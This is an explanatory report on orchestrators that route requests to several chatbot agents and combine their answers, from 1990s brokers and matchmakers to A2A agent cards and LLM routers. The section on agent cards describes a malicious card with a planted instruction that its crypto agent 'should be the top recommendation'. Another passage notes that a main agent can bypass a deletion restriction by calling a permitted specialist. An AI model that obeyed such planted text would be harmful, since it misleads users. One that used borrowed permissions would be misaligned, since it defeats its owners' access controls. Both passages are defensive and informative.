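# Orchestrators that combine the answers of several chatbot agents

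## What an orchestrator does with several chatbots

An orchestrator is a program that takes a person's request, selects which of several chatbots to send it to, gathers their replies and returns one answer. The person sees a single assistant and may not know that others were involved. Amazon, Microsoft and IBM sell software for building orchestrators out of large language models, but the role is older than these models. Multi-agent researchers in the 1990s wrote about brokers, which fetch a result from a provider on the requester's behalf, and matchmakers, which only name the provider.

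The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes an AI agent as a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them with some independence, using tools when a goal requires them. This report uses "agent" more narrowly, to mean a chatbot that accepts a message in ordinary language, may look something up or run a program, and sends a message back. A specialist agent is a chatbot that the orchestrator can consult, usually covering one domain, data source or skill.

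Many specialists are also black-box agents, whose descriptions and replies outsiders can read but whose inner workings they cannot inspect. In *One Agent To Rule Them All*, Clarke, Peper and colleagues (2022) designed their orchestrator around this limit because the companies behind most commercial assistants keep those workings secret. The Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard for delegating tasks between agents from different makers, is designed around the same limit. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which maintains the standard, the delegating agent gets no access to the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

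For example, a traveller who has booked two flights and bought travel insurance might ask whether her connection is long enough and whether her insurance pays if she misses it. The airline's bot can look up the booking, which shows a connection of 50 minutes. The insurer's bot can look up the policy, which covers missed connections only if at least 90 minutes were scheduled. Fifty minutes might be enough to walk between gates, but the insurance will not pay if she misses the second flight. An assistant needs both the booking and the policy to tell her this, and neither bot has access to the other's records.

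### Three ways to reach two bots

The traveller could open two chats. She would read "50 minutes" in one, find the 90-minute rule in the other and compare the two herself. Most people use several assistants this way, and Clarke and colleagues count the effort of learning which one is good at what as a burden. Putting the assistants on the same device does not remove that effort. Amazon's Voice Interoperability Initiative, launched in 2019, aimed at products that carry several voice assistants at once, but the user still had to decide which one to wake.

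Both bots could also join one shared chat, where each replies under its own name. In a common version, they take turns. OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs* calls this a "handoff". For example, a triage agent greets the customer, then passes the whole conversation to a billing agent, which writes the next reply. In a shared chat, the traveller would find both facts in one place, though she might still have to put them together.

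In the third arrangement, she talks to one visible bot, the orchestrator, which consults the others out of her sight and writes the reply itself. OpenAI calls this pattern "agents as tools" because the managing agent calls each specialist much as it would call a calculator, and it remains responsible for the final answer. Users seem to like this arrangement, at least in *One Agent Too Many* (2024), where participants significantly preferred a single interface to choosing among agents themselves.

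### From request to answer

Q is the request, a₁ to aₙ are the available agents, r₁ to rₙ are their responses, and R is the answer that the user finally reads. Clarke and colleagues use nearly the same symbols and define the problem as finding the agent and response that resolve Q, given Q, the agents and the responses. They assume that at least one response is good enough on its own. In the traveller's case none is, and R has to contain something that appears in neither r₁ nor r₂.

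Before any request arrives, somebody has to describe what each agent can do. Clarke and colleagues tried two kinds of description: sample questions that an agent can handle, and text from its public product pages. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for building agents, a developer writes a short description of each specialist agent, and the main agent uses these descriptions to choose among them. Microsoft gives "Searches HR policy documents for employee-related questions" as a good example and warns against "This agent can help with questions." Under A2A, the specialist's owner publishes the description. Jones and Blount (2026) explain in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* that this "Agent Card" lists the agent's skills, the ways to reach it and its security requirements.

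An orchestrator's descriptions of its chatbots can become outdated. Microsoft's *Connect to an existing Copilot Studio agent* warns that the main agent keeps its own copy of a specialist's description, and continues to use it after the specialist's owner rewrites the original, until someone edits the copy by hand. If the insurance bot stopped handling missed connections, an orchestrator could keep sending it those questions for months.

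When Q arrives, the orchestrator splits the traveller's sentence into two questions: how long is the connection on this booking, and on what conditions does this policy pay for a missed one? It then chooses an agent for each question, which is easy here but much harder with forty agents whose descriptions overlap.

Next, the orchestrator sends each agent its question and the context it needs, such as a booking reference for the flight bot or a policy number for the insurance bot. Copilot Studio passes the whole conversation by default, but a developer can switch that off so that the specialist receives only its task. With the full conversation, a specialist can work out what "it" refers to in "if I miss it", but the insurer's bot would also receive everything the traveller had told the airline.

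The order of the questions also matters. If the orchestrator asks both bots at once, it waits only as long as the slower reply takes, but it must then compare 50 with 90 itself. If it asks the flight bot first and includes "the connection is 50 minutes" in its question to the insurance bot, the insurance bot can apply its own rule and reply that the policy does not pay. This takes longer, but the agent that has the policy does the reasoning, which seems safer when the policy has further conditions that the orchestrator has never seen.

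Then the orchestrator collects the replies. In the example, r₁ gives 50 minutes and r₂ gives the 90-minute condition. Real replies are often less tidy, because an agent may find nothing, ask a question of its own, or confidently answer a question outside its field. Microsoft therefore tells developers to test with mismatched questions, such as one about the weather when the only specialists handle human resources and IT.

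What happens to the replies depends on the method, and the literature has three.

In routing, the orchestrator chooses which agent to ask before any agent has answered, based on the request and the agents' descriptions. If it picks only one, that agent's response becomes the answer (R = rᵢ) and the others never receive the request.

Response selection means sending the request to several agents and returning one of their answers unchanged. It requires a call to each agent, but the orchestrator can detect when an agent that seemed suited to the request has failed at it.

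Fusion means writing a new answer from several agents' answers. The new answer can combine facts from different agents, but it can also contain mistakes that none of them made.

The methods differ in how much of the traveller's question they can answer. An orchestrator that routes all of Q to the flight bot returns "50 minutes", which is correct but doesn't cover the insurance. One that selects between r₁ and r₂ also gives her only half an answer, though both responses are correct. Fusion can produce the full answer. Most practical systems mix the methods, for instance by routing to two agents out of twenty and fusing their responses.

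Some orchestrators fuse answers without being asked to. On Microsoft's support forum, Turlej (2025) asked why a main agent in Copilot Studio was summarising an IT assistant's reply instead of relaying it word for word. A Microsoft moderator answered that this was expected behaviour and that the main agent interprets and condenses whatever it receives before it writes to the user. This hardly matters for a casual question, but a builder might well prefer the original wording for an insurance condition with a number in it.

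The orchestrator's last step is to send the user a single answer, which Microsoft's guidance suggests is harder than it sounds. A specialist has no built-in information that it is working for an orchestrator, so unless its instructions forbid it, it tends to write to the user directly, and the user gets duplicate or partial messages. This turns the third arrangement, where the specialists are hidden, into the second, where they appear in the chat. Microsoft says specialists should be "researchers, not responders", and advises developers to forbid direct replies both in each specialist's standing instructions and in every task the main agent delegates. It also recommends explicitly instructing the main agent to invoke the specialists, wait for all of them, combine their findings, and then respond.

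### Systems in use in 2026

Makers use different names for much the same parts. Amazon and IBM have "supervisors" and "collaborators", while Microsoft has "main" or "parent" agents with "child" and "connected" agents under them.

*Use multi-agent collaboration with Amazon Bedrock Agents*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes a mortgage assistant in which a supervisor agent decides whether a customer's question concerns an existing mortgage, a new one or something general, then routes it to one of three collaborator agents. The developer defines each agent's role in ordinary language and tries to keep the roles from overlapping. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*, the product closed to new customers on July 30, 2026, but continues to run for existing ones with no planned end date. AWS points everyone else to AgentCore, a newer platform where a supervisor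 can call specialists as tools. Anything more elaborate requires the developer's own code, and AWS acknowledges that the old routing mode "is not straightforward today" on AgentCore.

Microsoft uses Copilot Studio on its own website. According to Microsoft's *New and improved* (2026), the site's assistant, Ask Microsoft, began as a single agent and slowed down as traffic and source material grew. Separate agents now cover Azure, Microsoft 365, pricing, trials and other areas, and a main agent coordinates them and can answer questions that span several products. The company reports a better customer experience but gives no before-and-after figures, so this is little more than evidence that the design runs at scale. The same update announced that Copilot Studio agents would be able to delegate to other makers' agents through A2A, with full availability in April 2026.

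In IBM's watsonx Orchestrate, supervisor agents use collaborator agents' descriptions to choose among them, according to IBM's *Overview*. The collaborators can be "native" agents that a customer builds inside the product or "external" agents from platforms such as Salesforce's.

Estonia's Bürokratt, a network of chatbots belonging to different public agencies, is harder to classify. The OECD's *Burokratt* (2025), an entry in its policy database last updated in November 2026, describes a single point of access that automatically directs people to the right source. Bürokratt was in use in 22 public-sector service environments as of March 2026. But GovInsider's *Estonia eyes cross-border interoperability for Bürokratt, its 'Siri of public services'*, written before 2026, listed the component that manages handovers between agencies' assistants as still to be built. It is unclear how much of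 the routing between agencies works today. In any case, directing a citizen to the right agency's chatbot is less ambitious than merging two agencies' answers.

### Why anyone builds the layer

One reason to combine chatbots is that some facts are available to only one of them. Clarke and colleagues asked several commercial assistants at how many miles the user would run out of gas. Alexa read out a passage about the mileage of old cars, Google Assistant quoted a website on what popular models can manage, and Houndify did not understand the question. Adasa, Ford's in-car assistant, replied that the fuel in the tank would last about 532 miles at the current 28 miles per gallon. Adasa is otherwise very narrow. It correctly answered about 3% of the test questions that at least one of the study's 19 assistants could answer. Google Assistant, the best of the 19, answered 48% correctly, so even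 it missed about half of what the group could cover.

Private data usually has a separate owner. Microsoft gives the example of a bank where one department runs an agent for mortgages and another runs an agent for account inquiries, and a customer asks about a mortgage payment and a balance together. Jones and Blount imagine a restaurant's agent ordering an ingredient from suppliers' agents, each of which may draw on information that its owner would never share. A specialist agent may also have permissions that the main agent lacks, and Microsoft warns developers that the main agent can get around a restriction by calling the specialist. For example, a main agent that isn't allowed to delete records could call a specialist that is.

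Using several agents also lets a company connect an HR bot that already works rather than rebuild it. IBM's *Orchestrating agents* describes a catalogue from which customers can add prebuilt agents, including some from IBM's partners. Splitting up an agent can also help when it has grown too large. In its advice on when to add other agents, Microsoft says a main agent may start to confuse its tools, topics and helpers once it has more than about 30 to 40 choices of action. This is a rule of thumb, which Microsoft tells developers to check against their own tests.

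OpenAI and Microsoft both advise developers to start with one agent and to split it only for a definite reason, because each extra agent adds delay and must be tested and governed. This advice is of little use to the traveller, since the airline and the insurer are not going to merge their records and no single agent can hold both facts. It applies fully where one company owns all the data and could give a single agent access to everything.

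## Matchmakers and brokers in earlier multi-agent research

The traveller's orchestrator could consult the airline's bot and the insurer's bot because a developer had connected it to both. On an open network, nobody makes these connections in advance. One agent needs information that another can supply, but neither has a record of the other. Klusch and Sycara (2001), in *Brokering and Matchmaking for Coordination of Agent Societies*, call this the connection problem. A fixed list of addresses soon goes out of date, because agents come online, change what they offer and disappear. Researchers in the 1990s dealt with this by adding a middle-agent, which helps requesters find or use providers.

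WARREN, a system for managing a share portfolio, had nine agents (Decker, Sycara and Williamson, 1996, *Modeling Information Agents*). Five supplied share prices, news and company filings, two combined such data, and one dealt with the user. The ninth was a matchmaker, the only agent whose name the others had from the start. Agents could join or leave at any time, in any order and under any name.

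### Who knows what

In *Middle-Agents for the Internet*, Sycara, Decker and Williamson (1997) classified middle-agents by who initially knows the requester's preferences and the provider's capabilities. Either kind of information may initially be known only to its owner, to its owner and the middle-agent, or to all three parties. Klusch and Sycara reproduce the nine resulting roles.

| | Only the provider knows its capabilities | The middle-agent knows them too | The requester knows them as well |
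|---|---|---|---|
| **Only the requester knows its preferences** | Broadcaster | Front-agent | Matchmaker or yellow pages |
| **The middle-agent knows them too** | Anonymizer | Broker | Recommender |
| **The provider knows them as well** | Blackboard | Introducer | Arbitrator |

A matchmaker makes public what each agent can do. The traveller's assistant could look up which agents answer questions about missed connections, pick the insurer's bot and write to it.

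A blackboard makes requests public instead. The assistant would post its question about the policy, and a bot that could answer would find it there and respond without first having described itself to anyone.

A broker collects the assistant's question and the bot's advertisement without publishing either. Neither side learns who the other is.

The table describes only the start of a relationship. Klusch and Sycara note that it leaves out what agents learn about each other over time, and a broker that has handled someone's requests for a year will have learned a lot. The matchmaker's place in the top row also seems doubtful, because in their formal specification a requester sends the matchmaker its preferences along with its request. To keep its preferences private, the requester would have to copy the whole directory and search it alone.

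### What the agents send each other

Many of these systems used KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language. A KQML message has a type, such as `ask-if` for a question or `tell` for a statement. It also has labelled fields for the sender, the receiver, the formal language of the content and the ontology, a vocabulary both sides have agreed on. Labrou and Finin's *A proposal for a new KQML specification* (1997) includes message types for dealing with middle-agents, which KQML calls facilitators.

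Matchmakers and brokers depend on the providers' advertisements. Decker and colleagues print one in full, from a WARREN agent that looked up share prices on a server called Security APL. The advertisement gives a price (zero), a response time (five seconds) and a reliability of 0.89. It lists the fields that a query may use, such as ticker symbol, company and exchange, and restricts the exchange to NYSE, AMEX or NASDAQ. It also sets a minimum interval for clients that want regular updates.

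Decker and colleagues treat an agent's advertisement as an implicit promise to accept any query of the advertised kind and work on it until the agent succeeds or concludes that it can't. The agent may refuse anything else. When it shuts down, it withdraws the advertisement, and the architecture is meant to guarantee this even after an unrecoverable error.

Suppose the insurer's bot is the provider and the traveller's assistant is the requester. With a matchmaker, the exchange runs as follows:

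1. The insurer's bot sends the matchmaker an `advertise` message that contains the kind of question it will answer.
2. The matchmaker stores the advertisement.
3. The assistant sends the matchmaker a `recommend-one` message with its question inside.
4. The matchmaker searches its stored advertisements and sends the best one on to the assistant in a `forward` message. It sends the whole advertisement because the assistant needs more than a name to contact the bot.
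5. The assistant puts its question to the bot in an `ask-if` message, and the bot answers it directly with `tell`.

With a broker, the advertising is the same but the rest is different:

1. The assistant sends the broker a `broker-one` message with its question inside.
2. The broker finds a suitable advertisement and sends the bot an `ask-if` message in its own name.
3. The bot replies to the broker with `tell`.
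4. The broker wraps this reply in a `forward` message and sends it to the assistant, leaving out the bot's name.

KQML also offers `recruit-one`, where the middle-agent forwards the question in the assistant's name and the bot replies directly to the assistant. The middle-agent doesn't have to relay the answer, but the assistant and the bot learn each other's identities. All three types have an "all" version for requesters that want every suitable provider. An agent that can't carry out a request replies with `sorry`.

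A broker must keep track of more than a matchmaker does. In Klusch and Sycara's specification, the matchmaker is finished with a request once it returns a ranked list of the best providers. The broker has to give each request a transaction number and record who is waiting for which result. If the broker crashes before returning a result, the requester is left waiting.

Most of the difficulty is in step 4 of the matchmaker's sequence, since a request rarely has the same wording as an advertisement. IMPACT, a platform from the University of Maryland, described each service with a verb and a noun, and arranged the verbs and nouns in hierarchies with numerical distances between terms. In Klusch and Sycara's example, a requester wants an agent that rents cars. No agent has advertised exactly that, so IMPACT searches neighbouring terms and finds agents that rent vehicles or Japanese cars.

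InfoSleuth, a retrieval system built at the research company MCC in Texas, compared the constraints in a request with those in each agent's advertisement. A request for data on contaminated sites in Austin would match an agent that advertised such data for Texas. In *Scalable Semantic Brokering over Dynamic Heterogeneous Data Sources in InfoSleuth*, Nodine, Ngu and colleagues (2001) accept any overlap between request and advertisement as a match, but they state that an overlap only means the agent might have something relevant.

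### Is it better to introduce agents or to stand between them?

Sycara, Decker and Williamson compared matchmakers and brokers in experiments, using WARREN for *Matchmaking and Brokering* (1996). In 1997 they compared the two designs on load balancing, robustness, privacy and changes in what agents request or offer. Brokered systems adapted faster when the available agents changed rapidly and met some privacy needs, but they were more vulnerable to certain failures.

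Brokered systems probably adapt faster because the broker chooses a provider for each request from its current list. A requester that got a provider's name from a matchmaker may keep sending messages to that provider after it has left. In WARREN, the requester would return to the matchmaker only after a message failed.

Brokers also make it easier to spread work among providers. A broker handles all the requests, so it can send the next one to whichever provider is free. WARREN's requesters instead chose at random among the suitable providers, which Decker and colleagues concede does not balance the load particularly well.

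If a broker goes down, every exchange that passes through it stops. Agents that use a matchmaker can carry on without it if they already have each other's addresses. Decker, Sycara and Williamson recommended that requesters store addresses for this reason, although stored addresses can become out of date.

Overload can make a broker useless even if it doesn't crash. In *Towards a Fault-Tolerant Multi-Agent System Architecture*, Kumar and Cohen sent a broker a request every 200 milliseconds and got answers in 34.4 milliseconds on average. When they had a single client send a request every 17 milliseconds, messages piled up in memory and response times grew without limit. They then set the broker to refuse new requests while the provider was busy. Response times returned to about their original level, but some requests got no answer.

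The privacy a broker offers is also limited, because it hides the requester and the provider from each other but handles all their traffic itself. Klusch and Sycara ask whether agents can trust a middle-agent not to resell their private profiles or copyrighted data to other agents it works with. A matchmaker has less data to resell, because the questions and answers don't pass through it.

Designers can also combine matchmakers and brokers. Decker and colleagues describe a manager agent that recruits several share-price agents as "employees". The employees withdraw their advertisements from the matchmaker, so outsiders can reach them only through the manager. Outsiders still find the manager through the matchmaker, but the manager acts as a broker that can balance the load and answer queries that no single employee could. This arrangement is very similar to the supervisors and collaborators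 that Amazon and IBM sell today.

### Using several brokers

Using more than one broker can avoid a single point of failure. But each agent registers with a particular broker, so if one broker fails, the remaining brokers need a record of the agents it was serving.

Kumar and Cohen solved this by treating the brokers as a team. Whenever an agent registers, its broker sends the agent's name and direct address to the other brokers. If a broker disappears, all the others try to contact its agents. Each agent accepts the first offer and refuses the rest, and the successful broker tells the other brokers to stop trying. The agents resend any interrupted requests.

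To test the scheme, Kumar and Cohen connected eight brokers to each other, along with a client and the only provider that could answer its requests. They killed the brokers one at a time, choosing ones that the client or the provider was using. The system kept working as long as one broker was left. Requests in progress when a broker failed took much longer than usual, but later ones did not. During normal operation, they found no statistically significant difference in response time between brokers with the team code and brokers without it.

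The whole experiment ran on one computer with no network connection. It shows recovery from a dead process but doesn't cover a broken network, where two groups of brokers might each conclude that the other had died.

In InfoSleuth, by contrast, agents can advertise to several middle-agents from the start. Its designers called these "brokers", but they are matchmakers in the terms used here, because they recommend agents and leave the requester to make contact. A middle-agent that receives a request searches its own advertisements and can pass the request to the others, up to a set number of hops. It then combines all the suggestions into one list.

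Nodine and colleagues compared this design with a single matchmaker. Under light loads, the response times were mostly within about 10% of each other. Under the heaviest load, with 16 data sources, the system with several matchmakers took 30% to 76% as long as the system with one, depending on the kind of query. Some of this gain must come from extra hardware, because each matchmaker in the larger system had its own computer, while the single matchmaker shared one with every other agent.

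Giving each matchmaker its own specialty helped further, cutting response times by 13% to 71% in the same setting. Each then had fewer advertisements to search and less need to consult the others.

Nodine and colleagues simulated failures in a system with five matchmakers and 20 data sources, where only one source could answer each query. With a mean failure time of one hour, the matchmakers that replied named the right source 75% of the time when each source had advertised to one matchmaker, and 100% of the time when each had advertised to all five.

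These figures leave out every query that got no reply. If those count as failures, the success rate rises only from about 58% to 63%. With a mean failure time of 15 minutes, it rises from about 7% to 17%. The exact gain is uncertain because reply rates varied by chance between runs. The gain is small because each requester in the simulation sent its query to only one matchmaker. If that matchmaker was down, the query went unanswered, however many others had the advertisement. Requesters also need the address of a second matchmaker to try.

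### What a middle-agent has to provide

Klusch and Sycara expect a middle-agent to find the right provider, interpret descriptions and requests, reconcile differences in vocabulary, store what it learns and sometimes query several sources itself. It also has to register agents and follow agreed protocols with them. Klusch and Sycara expect it to be reliable too, and they divide reliability into service quality and trust.

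Service quality covers both the information and the mediation. The data should be correct, complete, consistent and recent. The middle-agent should work quickly, keep working when a provider fails, and guarantee that its clients will not lose data or revenue. A broker that loses its pending transactions in a crash would not meet that last requirement.

Requesters need a way to check facts about a provider before they deal with it, or to have the middle-agent check for them. Both requesters and providers also need assurance that they can trust the middle-agent. Klusch and Sycara suggest certificates, reputation scores based on past behaviour, and tying each agent's name to the person who deployed it, so that somebody is responsible if the agent misbehaves.

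They also distinguish brokers from mediators, which divide a query among several sources, resolve conflicts between the answers and integrate them. By this definition, an orchestrator that routes the traveller's question to one bot is a broker, while one that asks both bots and combines their answers is closer to a mediator. InfoSleuth gave the mediator's job to a separate query agent, which got the names of suitable sources from a matchmaker, sent each source part of the query and merged the results.

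### Which assumptions still hold for chatbots

The structural findings carry over almost unchanged to agents built on language models, because they depend on the path that messages take. An orchestrator that relays every question and answer is a single point of failure, can be overloaded by one busy client, and handles everything that the user and the specialists write.

The Security APL agent's advertisement listed the fields it could handle, and a query about anything else could not succeed. If an agent's abilities changed, it could send a new advertisement. A chatbot's prose description sets no such limit, and its owner can change what the bot does well by replacing the underlying model without updating the description. The description also doesn't constrain how the bot responds. A chatbot may well give a confident wrong answer to a query that a KQML agent would answer with `sorry`.

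Formal messages have mostly gone too. KQML agents could choose which message types to support, but, according to *The KQML Language*, any standard type they did support had to work in the standard way. A broker could therefore recognise an answer by its type and match it to the right request by its reference number, without understanding the content. An orchestrator can still match a reply to the call that produced it, but it has to read the text to find out whether the specialist has answered, refused or asked a question back. But formal messages had not solved the problem of meaning. In *Dynamic Service Matchmaking Among Agents in Open Information Environments*, Sycara, Klusch and colleagues (1999) described a major complication, which was that providers and requesters usually could not understand each other. Language models remove much of that problem, because the airline's bot and the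 insurer's bot can discuss a missed connection without a shared ontology.

The weakest assumption was that agents would advertise themselves truthfully. The Security APL agent reported its own reliability of 0.89, and the advertisement format had no field for independent verification. This did little harm in WARREN, where one research group built all the agents and they did not compete for customers. The risk is greater for an orchestrator that chooses among different companies' chatbots, because each company writes its own bot's description and may profit from every request the bot receives. Providers can also bid for individual tasks, as in the older Contract Net protocol, but a bid is still the provider's own account of what it can do.

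## Finding out what each agent can do and choosing one before asking

Before any agent replies, an orchestrator that routes a request has to predict which one will answer it well. It can base that prediction on a written description of each agent, example requests, past results, or a classifier trained with labelled questions.

### Four ways to represent an ability

Describing each agent in writing takes the least work. Someone writes a few sentences about the insurer's bot, and the orchestrator compares them with the traveller's request. The simplest comparison counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. The orchestrator can also turn both texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings, and pick the description nearest to the request. Or a language model can read all the descriptions and choose an agent. When an agent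 changes, someone has to rewrite its description, and the new text takes effect at once.

Example requests work in a similar way, except that the orchestrator looks for the stored examples that most resemble the new request and picks the agent they belong to. Examples can capture how customers write. A traveller's question "will I get my money back?" shares no words with the description "answers questions about policy conditions", but it may well match a stored example. When an agent gains or loses a skill, its owner adds or deletes examples.

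Descriptions and examples show what an agent is supposed to do, so to record what it can do, a developer sends the same test questions to every agent and marks each answer right or wrong. When a new request arrives, a method called k-nearest neighbours (kNN) finds the k most similar test questions and calculates how often each agent got them right. If the insurer's bot answered nine of the ten nearest questions correctly and the airline's bot answered two, the request goes to the insurer's bot. If the insurer replaces the model behind its bot, the old marks are out of date and the developer has to run the test questions again.

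A trained classifier also starts from labelled questions, but it uses them during training to adjust its parameters until it can predict the right agent from a question's wording. It doesn't have to search the stored questions afterwards, but adding or changing an agent usually means retraining it.

### Six chatbots behind one broker

*A Novel Multi-agent-based Chatbot Approach to Orchestrate Conversational Assistants* (Zolitschka, 2020) used a classifier to apply the broker idea to chatbots. The user writes to one bot, which consults six hidden ones. Zolitschka ruled out a matchmaker because it would leave the user to choose a bot.

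Two of the hidden bots, Mitsuku and Rosie, made small talk. Two others answered general-knowledge questions, one from Quora data and the other from Wikipedia data. The fifth solved algebra word problems, and the sixth answered questions about insurance from a German insurer's dataset. Together, the six bots had 116,060 distinct questions with stored answers. The algebra bot had 34.39% of these and the insurance bot had 1.83%.

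The broker and its helper agents work as follows:

1. A preprocessing agent strips out punctuation and very common words, reduces the remaining words to their stems and weights them. A stem counts for more if it is frequent in one question but rare in the rest.
2. A learning agent trains five types of classifier on the bots' questions and keeps the best. This was a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that separates two groups of examples by the widest margin. The agent repeats the training whenever somebody adds, removes or changes a chatbot.
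3. When a request arrives, a decomposing agent splits it at the question marks.
4. The classifier picks one chatbot for each part.
5. A planning agent decides the order of the calls. In the test, all of them could run at once.
6. A composing agent joins the answers together, and the broker returns the result.

To test this, Zolitschka paired up the questions, which gives 6.73 billion possible two-part requests, and drew from them at random, leaving out questions used to train the classifier. The system successfully answered 94.78% of the requests, compared with 73.78% for an adapted version of Evorus, an earlier system that learns from user feedback but received none in this test.

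An orchestrator is more likely to make a mistake on a two-part request because it has to pick a bot for each part. If it picks correctly 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets both parts right about 94% of the time (0.97 × 0.97). A score of 94.78% on whole requests would therefore mean slightly over 97% accuracy on each part.

However, the baseline results suggest that the study scored each part of a request separately, not whole requests. One baseline sent practically everything to the algebra bot, whose share of the questions was 34.39%. This baseline should have completed about 12% of the two-part requests (0.3439 squared), but its reported score is 33.82%, which is 34.39% multiplied by the splitting step's accuracy of 98.33%. The same calculation reproduces the 16.39% that Zolitschka reports for choosing among the six bots at random. If the main results were also scored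 by part, the classifier completed about 91% of whole requests and the adapted Evorus about 55%.

In either case, the test mainly measures routing. The reply stored in the dataset counted as correct, so a bot could not get its own questions wrong. The two parts of a request never depended on each other, and joining two finished answers is easy. The six sources also differed greatly in style. Algebra problems are easy to tell from small talk, but two insurers' bots would get almost identical questions. The overall score is also a poor measure of routing to the insurance bot, because a classifier that never chose it could still be right about 98% of the time.

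### What agents publish about themselves

Zolitschka had a complete list of the questions each chatbot could answer. An orchestrator that consults other companies' black-box agents usually has only the information their owners publish, which under the A2A protocol is the agent card.

The current version of A2A is 1.0, which the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* describes as the first stable specification. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) dates it to March 12, 2026, and MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* still list 1.0.0 as the supported version in November 2026. Guides from 2025 are wrong about many details, including the address where an orchestrator should look for an agent's card.

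A card is a structured text file at a fixed address on the owner's website. Eight of its 14 possible fields are compulsory: the agent's name, description, version and network addresses, the formats it accepts, the formats it returns, its "capabilities" and its "skills". Despite its name, the "capabilities" field covers technical features, such as sending a reply in pieces. The "skills" field lists what the agent can do for a user. Each skill has a name and a description, and can also have tags and sample requests. The insurer's card might list a skill called "missed-connection cover" with the sample request "Does my policy pay if I miss my second flight?"

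An agent's owner writes its agent card, which contains a description of the agent and example requests. Ghumare says routing agents use the skills field to decide whether to send an agent work, and calls the example requests "closer to product copy than to documentation".

The card has a version number, from which an orchestrator should be able to tell when to read the card again. specification.website's *A2A Agent Cards* advises owners to raise the number whenever they change a skill's identifier, a network address or the technical capabilities. This advice doesn't cover changes to the underlying model, so a card can go out of date without a new version number.

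Few organisations publish cards so far. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) checked 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a directory from APIs.io, lists 421 providers with a card, 258 of which conform to version 1.0.0.

Owners can sign their cards cryptographically. A signature proves who published the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its description of the agent is true. Other proposals have the same gap. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) describes registries that record when each agent's registration expires, and a search service that drops expired, revoked or untrusted agents. This would keep an orchestrator from calling an agent that had shut down, but not one that was bad at its job.

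Guirao Aguilera and colleagues had two people read all 310 cards. The readers judged 282 harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card belonged to a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein. The card's marketing claims included an instruction that Einstein "should be the top recommendation" for questions about crypto agents. An orchestrator that gives card text to a language model might follow that instruction before exchanging any messages with Einstein.

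Language models can screen cards too, with mixed results. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues had nine models classify the same 310 cards. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 bad ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged 46% of the harmless ones. Neither the human readers nor the models tried out the agents, so although they could spot a boast or a hidden instruction, they would probably miss a false description that was modest and plausible.

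### How well do descriptions predict performance?

Wu, Mammadli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentSearchBench* with 9,759 real agents from OpenAI's GPT Store, Google Cloud Marketplace and a third platform. They generated 2,952 specific requests and ran 20 promising agents on each. A language model graded the replies from 1 to 5, and a grade of 4 or 5 counted as success. On a sample of 500 runs, its verdicts matched human graders' verdicts 97% of the time.

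Wu and colleagues then tested 13 search methods for finding suitable agents from their descriptions. With the best method, about 38% of the top-ranked agents had succeeded. For 259 general goals, which are closer to what people often type, the best method reached 23%. The true figures are presumably somewhat higher, because an agent that nobody had run on a request could not count as a success.

The methods were also poor at ranking good candidates. Wu and colleagues gave them the 20 best agents for each request and scored the first choice on a scale where 100 means a top performer. On the specific requests, a random order scored 51, the best method scored 67, and one method scored slightly below random. Most of these methods compare texts, and agents with similar descriptions often performed differently.

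Adding usage examples to the descriptions improved most of the search methods. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers have often run these examples themselves. If so, the examples are a weak record of past results.

They also tried short auditions, in which a language model writes a few test questions, sends them to the candidates and uses the replies to revise the ranking. This had little effect in their own results, although they say it can improve rankings substantially. On 100 general goals, three of the four ranking methods improved by 0.4% to 1.6% on the main measure, and the fourth got 2.7% worse. The auditions helped most when the candidates' replies differed clearly in quality. Auditions require a call to every candidate, so an orchestrator would probably run them when it adds an agent, not for each request.

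### Routers that choose between language models

Researchers have studied a related problem, language-model routing, in much more detail. A router chooses between general-purpose models that could all attempt the request, usually to save money by sending easy requests to cheap models.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, write the objective as

U(m) = (1 − λ) · p(m) − λ · c(m)

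where p(m) is the predicted probability that model m will answer this request correctly, c(m) is its cost on a comparable scale, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much cost matters. The router picks the model with the highest U.

For example, an expensive model might have a 90% chance of being right at a cost of 1, and a cheap one an 80% chance at a cost of 0.1. With λ = 0, the router considers only accuracy and picks the expensive model. With λ = 0.2, the expensive model scores 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.52 and the cheap one scores 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.62, so the router picks the cheap one. The two scores are equal at λ = 0.1.

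Predicting p(m) is the hard part, since the cost is easy to look up. Developers usually run every model on thousands of questions with known answers and record which ones it gets right. They convert each question into an embedding and train a program to predict from it whether a model will answer correctly. Some routers estimate each model's chance directly, some use the results from similar past questions, and some learn which of two models is likely to do better. RouteLLM, an early router, was trained on people's preferences between answers.

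Router developers typically report that their methods beat earlier ones, but they test with different models and questions. When Lu and colleagues ran 21 methods under the same conditions on five benchmarks, the top five differed by only 0.22 percentage points on average. The best method averaged 77.01%, and plain kNN averaged 76.95%.

All the routers scored far below the oracle ceiling, the accuracy of a selector that always picks a correct answer when there is one. The gap between the best router and this ceiling ranged from 10.6 to 29.4 points.

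*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) compares routers with the simpler alternative of sending everything to the best single model. The comparison used eight small models and four standard tests.

| Test | Best single model | Oracle ceiling | Best router's gain over the single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 87.3% | 97.0% | 1.4 points |
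| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 65.7% | 93.7% | 2.6 points |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 66.0% | 86.0% | 1.5 points |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 60.7% | 91.3% | 2.3 points |

The best router gained only 7.5% to 14.4% of what perfect choices would have gained, and even these gains are uncertain. For a group of three trained routers, Shihab and colleagues calculated a confidence interval for the gain that accounts for picking the winner after seeing the results. The interval included zero on all four tests.

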